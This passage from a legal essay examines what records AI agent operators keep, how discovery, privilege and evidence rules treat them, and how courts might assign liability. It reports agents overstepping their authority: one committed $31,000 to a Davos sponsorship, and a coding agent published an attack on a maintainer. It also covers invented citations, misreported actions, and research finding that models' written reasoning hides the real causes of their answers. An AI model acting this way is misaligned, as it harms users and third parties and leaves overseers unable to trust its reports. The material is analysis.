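When lawyers do allow a report, they help write it. One lawyer tells investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Written recommendations worry lawyers most. If a report lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, the victims of a later breach can cite the other six against the client.

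Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the client's security had been good, so the worst failures, from which companies have the most to learn, are the least likely to be explained in writing. Investigators also complained that lawyers make mistakes when they relay technical advice orally. One said he wasn't going to read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Without a report, IT staff lose a document that could help them ask for a bigger budget.

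The effect on security work before a breach was much smaller. Some lawyers toned down security assessments, and one told a security firm to leave an alarming assessment as a draft. But most interviewees thought the fear of creating evidence rarely stopped companies from taking precautions, because preventing an attack is worth so much to them.

Interviews can't show how common these practices are, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not speak to companies' in-house general counsel. They suspect that some specialist law firms exaggerate the risk of lawsuits to protect their business, since most breaches never lead to a lawsuit. For AI agents, the study suggests that lawyers may accept automatic traces but discourage engineers from writing down why an agent failed.

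### Why privilege rarely covers logs

Lawyers limit written reports partly because they can't be sure a court will keep them confidential. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representative prepares because it expects a lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes overcome this protection by showing that it substantially needs the material and can't reasonably get an equivalent.

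Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection normally don't cover an agent's traces. The system creates them automatically in the ordinary course of business, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit, and sending them to a lawyer afterwards doesn't make them privileged. Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so an engineer must still answer questions about what the agent did.

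Putting lawyers in charge of routine checks doesn't do much to keep them from being disclosed either. After a breach, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold its 2013 and 2014 technology audits. Schwarcz and colleagues recount that the court considered the audits normal business functions, even though Premera had asked its lawyers to supervise them. A retailer that tests its refund agent every month should expect a court to treat those tests the same way.

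### The Capital One report

Reports on a specific incident are harder to classify. In 2019 Capital One discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of about 100 million customers. The bank and its law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, signed an agreement for the security company Mandiant to investigate at the law firm's direction. Capital One claimed that Mandiant's report was work product, but in *In re Capital One* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020), Judge Anthony Trenga ordered the bank to give it to the customers who were suing.

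A lawsuit was clearly likely when Mandiant began its investigation. But Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the threat of a lawsuit. Mandiant had agreed to provide the same services about six months before Capital One discovered the breach, and the bank had classified Mandiant's fee as a "business critical" expense. Capital One also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it needed the report for business reasons.

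Capital One warned that the ruling would encourage companies to stop keeping investigators on retainer, or to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. Trenga replied that companies could protect legal work by using different vendors, contracts or teams. The later interviews suggest that the bank's concern was reasonable. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. That is one person's estimate, but several other lawyers also said the ruling had changed their practice.

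Many operators will probably hire a vendor to monitor their agents and explain any failures. If the contract already promises an explanation of every incident, the operator will have trouble claiming that a particular explanation was prepared for its lawyers.

### Asking a chatbot about a legal problem

An employee might also discuss an agent's failure with a chatbot, and courts have begun to disagree about whether such conversations are protected. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work on his defense and later shared the results with his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the roughly 31 documents that recorded the conversations, because neither privilege nor work-product protection applied.

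Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others. Heppner had also used Claude without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff wrote that if they had told him to use it, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, as an outside expert can.

Six weeks later, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) was more willing to protect a party's use of AI. Archie Morgan was suing his former employer for discrimination without a lawyer. She held that the federal civil rules can protect material that a party without a lawyer prepares for a lawsuit, and that using an outside company's AI doesn't automatically forfeit the protection. Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had used with his employer's confidential information. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use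 of Generative AI* describes another ruling in favor of a plaintiff who had used ChatGPT, in which the court called AI programs "tools, not persons".

None of these rulings concerned an agent's logs. Under *Morgan*, an operator might be able to protect from discovery an analysis that it prepares with AI for an expected lawsuit. That protection probably wouldn't cover the retailer's refund traces, which it would have made even if it didn't expect a lawsuit. An engineer who asks a public chatbot whether the company is to blame, before anyone has called a lawyer, may create evidence that the customers can use against the company.

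An order like the one in *Morgan* could make it harder for plaintiffs to study an operator's traces. The *Morgan* order bars both sides from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibits training on the information, restricts sharing it and allows it to be deleted. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that people without lawyers may be unable to afford such tools. A customer who received 30,000 confidential traces but could not afford one might have to read them without AI.

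Expert witnesses who use AI may need to keep more records. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a district judge held that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts.

### When later repairs can be evidence

A company may also worry that improving its monitoring will look like an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses this by barring plaintiffs from using later repairs, called subsequent remedial measures, to prove negligence or a product defect. If the retailer installs a monitor after its customers lose money, the customers can't use the new monitor to prove to a jury that the retailer was careless before.

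Plaintiffs can use the new monitor as evidence for other purposes, such as proving that monitoring was feasible if the retailer denies it. If the retailer claims that nobody could have checked refunds in real time, plaintiffs can try to show that it started doing so a month later. The retailer has a better chance of keeping the new monitor out of the trial if it admits that monitoring was possible but defends its earlier choice not to do it.

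*Tuer v. McDonald* (1997) concerned a patient who died while waiting for heart surgery. After his death, the hospital changed its rules on when to stop giving a blood thinner. Maryland's highest court agreed that his widow could not use the change as evidence, because the doctors did not claim that the new approach had been impossible, only that it had seemed unsafe at the time.

Rule 407 excludes evidence of a repair only if the repair came after the plaintiff's injury. Suppose the retailer improves its monitoring on day 10, but the fault continues until day 20. A customer who lost money on day 5 can't use the improvement to prove negligence, but one who lost money on day 15 can. Some federal appeals courts have also held that the rule doesn't cover the investigation that led to a repair. The jury might then see a report recommending a monitor without learning that the retailer bought one.

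### Wiretap claims and European limits on retention

Recording too much can also lead to lawsuits. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and it forbids outsiders to intercept communications without consent. Victims can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. If an operator's agent illegally recorded 30,000 calls, the claims could reach $150 million, compared with the $600,000 that the refund fault cost over 20 days.

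Using an outside vendor adds to the risk, because plaintiffs can portray the vendor as an eavesdropper. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), customers of Verizon and other companies sued Google over software that transcribed and analyzed their customer-service calls. The court let the case continue because Google was allegedly able to use the calls to improve its own AI. An operator can reduce this risk by telling people about the recording before a conversation begins and forbidding its vendor to use the data for anything but monitoring.

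The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data companies may collect and requires them to delete or anonymize it once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. In 2019 Berlin's data-protection authority fined the landlord Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million over an archive that could not delete tenants' old records. The company challenged the fine.

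Under the GDPR, a company can refuse a person's request for deletion if it needs the data for a legal claim. But the mere possibility of a future lawsuit would not justify keeping every trace forever. An operator could keep version numbers, tool calls and approvals for years, and delete customers' messages and bank details much sooner. The remaining record might still show who approved a payment without proving which customer lost money.

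### Why deliberate ignorance is also risky

An operator that avoids looking for faults can still be negligent, because a court may decide that it should have known about them. Where the law requires actual knowledge, courts sometimes accept willful blindness instead. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if it believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The defendant had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

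A retailer that turned off a monitor because the monitor kept finding wrong refunds would probably be willfully blind, and could then face the punitive damages it had hoped to avoid. A haulage firm that never thought about monitoring its invoicing agent might be negligent, but it would not be willfully blind.

Legal advice to limit records can also backfire, because privilege doesn't protect advice that a client uses to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to teenagers' mental health. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" their research. Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to apply the crime-fraud exception to privilege, a much lower bar than finding that Meta committed fraud.

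Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". On July 16, 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn the ruling because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber's *Case Updates* (2026). Lawyers who tell engineers to leave an agent's failures out of a report now have to consider that a judge may read that advice.

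The absence of a record can hurt the defense even when no court would penalize its loss. Without traces, the retailer may be unable to show that an employee approved a payment, that a customer entered the wrong account number, or that a fault affected 200 people instead of 30,000.

Federal prosecutors may also ask about missing AI records. On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo telling them to consider whether a company's records reliably show what its AI did and what people instructed, decided and warned about. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), the memo specifically mentions zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. The memo creates no new legal duty, and it guides prosecutors rather than private plaintiffs. Still, a company that chose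 zero retention to avoid discovery may have to justify that choice to a prosecutor on other grounds.

### Protecting the analysis but not the log

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for investigating cyber incidents. It would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved, and companies could share their findings with insurers and regulators without losing the privilege. They also propose an evidence rule modeled on Rule 407. In return, companies would have to disclose standardized facts about each breach for victims and regulators to use.

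The privilege would not cover security work before a breach. If it did, companies could hide ordinary computer logs by involving a consultant. The same approach for agents would protect an engineer's candid explanation of the refund fault, but customers could still obtain the traces and alerts.

A 2005 federal law makes a similar distinction for hospitals. They can send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organizations in confidence, but the law doesn't protect a patient's own medical record. Federal law also bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, but the board's regulations allow the use of investigators' factual reports.

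Such a privilege would hurt victims, because an internal report may be the only document that shows why a manager refused to pay for a monitor. Mandatory disclosure could make up for this only if lawmakers required companies to reveal what they knew before the failure as well as how it happened. A safe harbor like Ohio's may encourage more record-keeping, because the company has to prove that it followed its own program.

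### More monitoring or less?

Liability probably encourages automatic logging and monitoring overall but discourages frank written explanations of failures. Operators can rarely keep routine logs out of discovery by involving lawyers, and they often need those logs to defend themselves. An explanation is easier to avoid because someone has to decide to write it.

Whether monitoring saves an operator money depends on how much victims would recover without the monitor's records. In the example of the misdirected refunds, the retailer's total cost with a monitor is $84,120. Monitoring is cheaper than doing nothing only if customers would recover more than about 70% of their $120,000 loss without traces. If the monitor cost $5,000 instead of $60,000, the threshold would be about 24%. Cheaper monitors could therefore increase monitoring even if the law stayed the same. Courts could also increase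 it by letting victims prove their losses in other ways.

The cybersecurity interviews support some optimism about monitoring, but they are an imperfect guide to AI agents because a company that watches for intruders is protecting its own money and secrets. An operator that checks its agent for mistakes may mainly protect other people, so it has less to gain from monitoring if those people are unlikely to sue.

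There seems to be no direct study of how agent operators respond to the risk of lawsuits. Surveys may not be reliable, because a company that stopped logging to avoid creating evidence has little reason to admit it. Data on how long operators set their systems to keep logs would be more useful. Researchers could check whether companies shortened their retention periods after courts ordered OpenAI to produce millions of conversations. They could also compare retention periods between operators whose customers can bring class actions and those whose customers have waived that right.

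## The records courts may come to expect from agent operators

An operator that expects to hand over its agent's logs in discovery still has to decide what to log. No court has published a list, but the operator can work out much of one from the questions a court would have to answer about almost any agent failure.

### Seven questions about a failure

In the table, "required" means that a law in force demands the record from some operators. "By analogy" means that lawmakers, courts or regulators have expected something similar in a related setting.

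| Question | Record | Element of negligence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorized the task? | The user's identity, the request and its time | Breach, and who shares the fault | Required in hospitals, by analogy elsewhere |
| What could the agent do, and what had people told it? | Every version of its instructions, permissions and spending limits | Breach | By analogy |
| Which model ran? | Version identifier, settings and changelog | Causation | By analogy (Colorado's law will cover some decisions from January 1, 2027) |
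| What did the agent do? | Each tool call, with its inputs and result | Causation and damage | Required in hospitals, by analogy elsewhere |
| Which alerts fired? | The alerts and the monitor's settings | Breach | By analogy |
| Who saw the alerts, and when? | Acknowledgments, staffing schedules and escalations | Breach and causation | By analogy |
| How did the agent stop? | The stop command and any later actions | Causation and damage | By analogy |

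The hospital entries come from the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. The rule requires hospitals to identify the users of systems that hold electronic patient data, and to record and examine activity in those systems. Although it predates AI agents, it covers an agent that changes a patient's medication in such a system. The analogies for alerts come mostly from the Target breach and the FTC's order against GoDaddy.

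Each of these records can mislead. If five clerks share a login, the log doesn't show which of them acted. An agent that starts when an email arrives has no user, so the operator needs to know who set up the trigger. A logged approval proves only that someone clicked a button, and a person who approved 400 actions in an hour had an average of nine seconds to review each one.

Instructions change often, and a system that stores only the current version can't show which instructions an agent had at an earlier date. The agent may also have picked up instructions from a document or web page. Das (2026), in *Decoding Duty of Care in the Agentic AI Era*, therefore recommends logging the material an agent retrieved and the data it sent out for external searches, along with the user, the tools and the model. Das is an executive at a security company, so his list reflects a vendor's view of good practice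 and doesn't establish what the law requires.

The record of what the agent did should come from the systems it acted on. An agent may report that it sent a refund when the payment failed, and only the payment system's records can show whether the payment went through. The operator should also keep the monitor's settings and test results, because an empty alert log could mean that nothing went wrong or, as at Equifax, that the monitor wasn't working. Payments already in a queue may continue to go out after someone stops the agent, so the time of the last payment matters more to the damages than the time of the stop command.

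### The $31,000 sponsorship

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

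*Acting with AI* uses this case to show how a court could allocate responsibility from a trace. The court would take the harmful step and ask:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as making a legal commitment, without asking for confirmation?

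Heyneman clearly gave the agent a goal, and sponsorship is an ordinary way into a conference, so the trace would probably connect the sponsorship to that goal but not contain his permission to spend $31,000. The paper treats the sponsorship as an unauthorized means to an authorized end and compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would then fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without a spending cap or a confirmation step, but Heyneman would share it if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

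If the agent had spent the money on something unrelated to Davos, no chain would connect the purchase to his request. The paper calls this drift and proposes holding the developer strictly liable for a defective design. That would require a court to treat the agent as a product, which courts have been slow to do with software.

Heyneman was using the agent for himself. In a company, the user, the operator and the developer would usually be different parties. Suppose an employee makes the same request through an agent that his employer bought and set to spend no more than $500. A single entry in the trace could then change who looks most responsible:

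| What the trace shows | Who looks most responsible |
|---|---|
| The employee approved a screen that displayed the full price | The user, though an outsider could still sue the employer for its employee's negligence |
| A manager had raised the limit to $50,000 and turned off confirmations | The operator |
| The limit was still $500, but the product did not enforce it | The developer |
| The approval screen asked "Confirm Davos booking?" and left out the price | The developer |
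| An alert reached the IT desk at 1 a.m., and the agent signed at 4 a.m. | The operator |

One weakness of the contractor comparison is that nobody can sue an agent, whereas a person injured by a human contractor can still sue the contractor when the client escapes liability. The paper therefore has to shift liability to a developer or deployer, which the ordinary contractor rule doesn't do by itself. If a court applied the comparison to operators, a company that told its agent only to "get us into Davos" could also escape liability more easily than one that gave careful instructions, because it specified less about the method.

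The organizers' claim for the unpaid sponsorship would also be a contract claim, not a negligence claim. The trace would still matter, because it would show what authority Heyneman had given the agent.

In the other cases in *Acting with AI*, the traces are less tidy. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The operator had reportedly given the agent broad freedom to find bugs and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. The evidence would be scattered across configuration files, scheduled tasks, drafts, comments on a code-hosting site and records of switches between models. The paper would divide the incident into stages because the operator authorized the blogging but perhaps not the attack.

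In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A trace could show whether they had checked the citations in a legal database or only asked the chatbot to confirm them. Under the paper's analysis, the lawyers would be at fault if the interface had displayed an instruction to verify citations, but the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the interface had presented invented cases as retrieved ones. The remaining case, based on *Garcia* and a similar suit against Character Technologies, concerns a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm without being instructed to. The developer would be liable under the paper's analysis.

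### Testing the "Reasonable Agent" standard

From these cases the paper derives a standard of care, mainly for developers. A "Reasonable Agent" would have:

- confirmation gates before any high-risk action, meaning one that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences
- visible information about sources and uncertainty
- periodic checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
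- tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and those checks

This standard is attractive partly because a court can check for these features without judging whether a model's output was reasonable. Some products already meet part of it. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex, for example, can ask for permission before they run commands or use the network. The paper points out that these permission requests address technical risks, while the Davos agent needed one before making a financial commitment.

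Applied literally to the refund agent, though, the standard would require a person to confirm every refund, because each one affects a third party. The Hand formula would not require that, because the reviews would cost far more than they could save. A gate only for refunds above a certain amount would be easier to defend. The paper recommends proportionate effort for its periodic checks, and the gates seem to need the same qualification.

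A gate can also do little good. The paper acknowledges that users may get used to confirming everything and that nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or users' behavior. Judges who asked only whether the features were present could repeat the mistake of treating a company's anti-discrimination policy as proof of fair treatment.

The standard is more convincing on autonomous modes. If a user knowingly turns off confirmations, the log records the choice, and an informed and specific waiver can increase the user's share of the fault. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a design that lets an agent publish invented accusations about someone. The standard is speculative, since no court appears to have adopted it. Its logging requirement has the most support in existing law.

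### Getting a trace into evidence

A judge must admit a trace before a jury can consider it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party offering the trace needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. An engineer who knows the logging system can testify, or the party can describe the process and show that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the record in writing instead, usually without coming to court.

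Authentication is mostly a problem for operators that want to use their own traces as evidence. When customers offer a trace that the retailer produced in discovery, many courts accept that production as enough proof that the trace is genuine.

A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the accurate-process route. The courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 cases. In 13, they at least mentioned testimony from a knowledgeable witness as another way to authenticate the evidence. A court in Mississippi rejected certificates for data from a UPS truck because they did not address the system's accuracy. The sample is small and includes only disputes that led to written opinions. Still, an operator would be wise to have an engineer who can explain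 how its logger sets the time, what it leaves out and how anyone knows it works.

A certificate establishes only that a record is authentic. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) notes that the other side can still object that the information in the record is unreliable. For example, an authentic log may contain a wrong fraud score.

The hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that they are true. It covers only statements by people, so an automatic entry recording a payment at 14:02 is not hearsay. Furman adds that cross-examination, the usual answer to hearsay, is impossible with an AI process.

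Traces also contain people's words. If a clerk typed "customer confirmed new account", the retailer would normally need the hearsay exception for regular business records to use the note as proof. Customers could use the note against the retailer more easily, because employees' statements about their work don't count as hearsay when their employer's opponent offers them.

The difficult entries are the agent's own claims, such as "The customer has approved this refund." Current hearsay rules don't clearly exclude such a claim, even though it may be false. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, with exceptions that would still admit some of them. A record of the customer's click is already better evidence than the agent's account of it, and the retailer would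 be much safer with the click record if courts adopted the proposal.

### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary's evidence committee, which Furman chairs, has considered a new rule for AI output that works like an expert's opinion. Rule 702 already requires reliable methods when an expert relies on AI. Proposed Rule 707 would apply similar requirements when a party offers the output without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

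Most of a trace would fall outside the rule, because reporting that a payment went out takes no expertise. The rule could apply to a monitor's estimate that a payment was 87% likely to be fraudulent, or to an AI system's explanation of why the refund agent failed. Under the revised draft, the party offering such output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced it, though in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. According to the draft's explanatory note, courts should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An operator that wanted to use its monitor's conclusions in its defense would therefore have a reason to keep the monitor's records as well as the agent's.

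Any record-keeping duty based on Rule 707 is speculative, because the rule is not in force and may never be. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish a first version, with the Justice Department dissenting. Many commenters thought its term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only AI but decided to consult technical experts before publishing it again. The Texas Law Review essay put the earliest possible effective date at December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggested that the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

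Ontario's draft rules would similarly let a court require a party that offers AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data, inputs and prompts (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee responsible, says that asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues produces a materially different result from asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. The judge would decide whether a party must reveal its prompts, and might exclude the evidence if the party refused. A retailer that used AI to summarize 30,000 refund traces could likewise be asked how it worded the request.

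### What an agent's written reasoning can prove

Many agents write out reasoning before they act, and Das recommends logging it for every action. Experiments give good reason to doubt that this reasoning explains why the agent acted as it did, although it can look like the best evidence in the trace.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a related test on models trained to reason at length, adding hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Developers have since replaced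 these models and the rates for current ones may differ, but a court can't assume that a model's written reasoning includes the real cause of its answer.

How much this matters depends on what a party wants to prove. Suppose the refund agent wrote, "The policy allows a $20 deduction," before each short refund. That doesn't establish that misreading the policy caused the fault, because the agent might have made the deduction for another reason and produced the sentence to fit. The sentence is useful on the question of breach either way, because anyone who read it on day one would have known to check the refunds. The same is true of the reasoning in the Hugging Face attack that treated the intrusion as unethical.

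Jurors might also read a passage of an agent's written reasoning as a confession, although an agent's words don't prove what anyone at the company knew. A judge can exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, and operators will probably ask for this often. The idea that courts will generally expect operators to keep written reasoning remains speculative. Some operators couldn't do so anyway, because their products show only a summary of it.

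### When nobody can rerun the model

A better way to investigate a cause is to repeat the task and change one thing at a time. One repetition proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If a fault occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a fault that occurs 5% of the time, an expert needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

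Repeated runs can also help divide responsibility. Suppose the agent issues 80 short refunds in 1,000 runs with the retailer's edited instructions, but only 8 in 1,000 with the developer's defaults. The edit then accounts for about 90% of the short refunds ((80 − 8) / 80). That would support a finding that the edit more likely than not caused any given one. Some courts accept similar reasoning in toxic-exposure cases when the exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease.

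All of this requires the model the agent used. Operators usually rent models from developers, who may retire old versions long before a trial. Even if a newer model with the same instructions never produced the fault, that would be little evidence about the old one. The expert would also need the original settings, the agent's stored memory and the results its tools returned, since a website it consulted may have changed.

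An operator whose rented model is retired never controlled it, unlike the driver in *Silvestri*, who failed to preserve his crashed car. The developer did control the model, and if it is also a defendant, plaintiffs could argue that its duty to preserve evidence covers the retired version. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numerical values that make up a model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes it technically possible to rerun a retired model, but it doesn't give an operator or an injured customer access to the weights.

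A requirement to keep old models available for lawsuits is speculative. As a more modest precaution, the operator could run the tests soon after an incident, while the model is still available, and save the results. A contract could also require the developer to give notice before retiring a version.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

The operator usually controls the main evidence against it, so plaintiffs may suspect that someone has edited a trace. One common safeguard uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data changes. Each log entry's hash also incorporates the hash before it:

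*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(entry<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash and every later one will no longer match. An operator with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, perhaps daily. The agent should not have permission to edit the log.

Hashes can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything. A hash chain can also conflict with privacy law if it includes customers' details, because deleting them breaks the chain. The operator can avoid this by storing the details separately and putting only a reference in the log.

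The law already requires some businesses to protect their records from tampering. American securities brokers must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with a complete, time-stamped history of changes. Courts may come to expect similar protection from other operators, but this is an inference from analogous cases, such as the German court's doubts about patient files that staff can change without a trace.

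A draft federal rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), might strengthen courts' expectations about the records agent operators keep. A party that challenged an item as an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence of fabrication. If it did, the other side would have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text, so it could apply to a log challenged as forged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists warning signs that the rules committee's reporter has proposed adding to the explanatory note, including inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata and gaps in the chain of custody. The committee has not approved the draft, and there is little sign of a widespread problem so far. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a January 2026 survey had seen a litigant challenge a photo, video or recording as a deepfake.

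### How long to keep records, and for which agents

Legal retention periods such as the AI Act's six months are often shorter than the time people have to sue. In California, people generally have two years to sue for personal injury, three for property damage and four for breach of a written contract. Keeping everything for four years has drawbacks, including privacy risks, so it makes sense to keep a compact record for longer than the full trace.

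A scheme for a company with several agents might look like this:

| Risk | Example | Recording and monitoring | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Booking meeting rooms | Actions and errors, with occasional checks | 90 days |
| Medium | Issuing refunds under a cap | Full trace, an automated monitor and a named person for alerts | Full trace for one year, compact record for four |
| High | Large payments or changes to medication | The same, plus approval before irreversible steps and tamper-evident storage | Full trace until the deadline for suing has passed |

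The compact record would hold the user, model version, tool calls, amounts and approvals. The Hand formula and Ohio's data-breach law both offer good support, by analogy, for matching precautions to risk. Das also recommends lighter oversight for basic chatbots than for financial decisions. The specific periods in the table are speculative, and a stricter industry-specific rule would override them.

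Such a scheme can fail if the company never reviews an agent's classification. An agent that books meeting rooms is low risk until someone lets it read email and pay for catering. If it then sends $30,000 to a fraudster, the company's 90-day log and occasional checks will be hard to defend, and the log will show when the agent gained access to the money.
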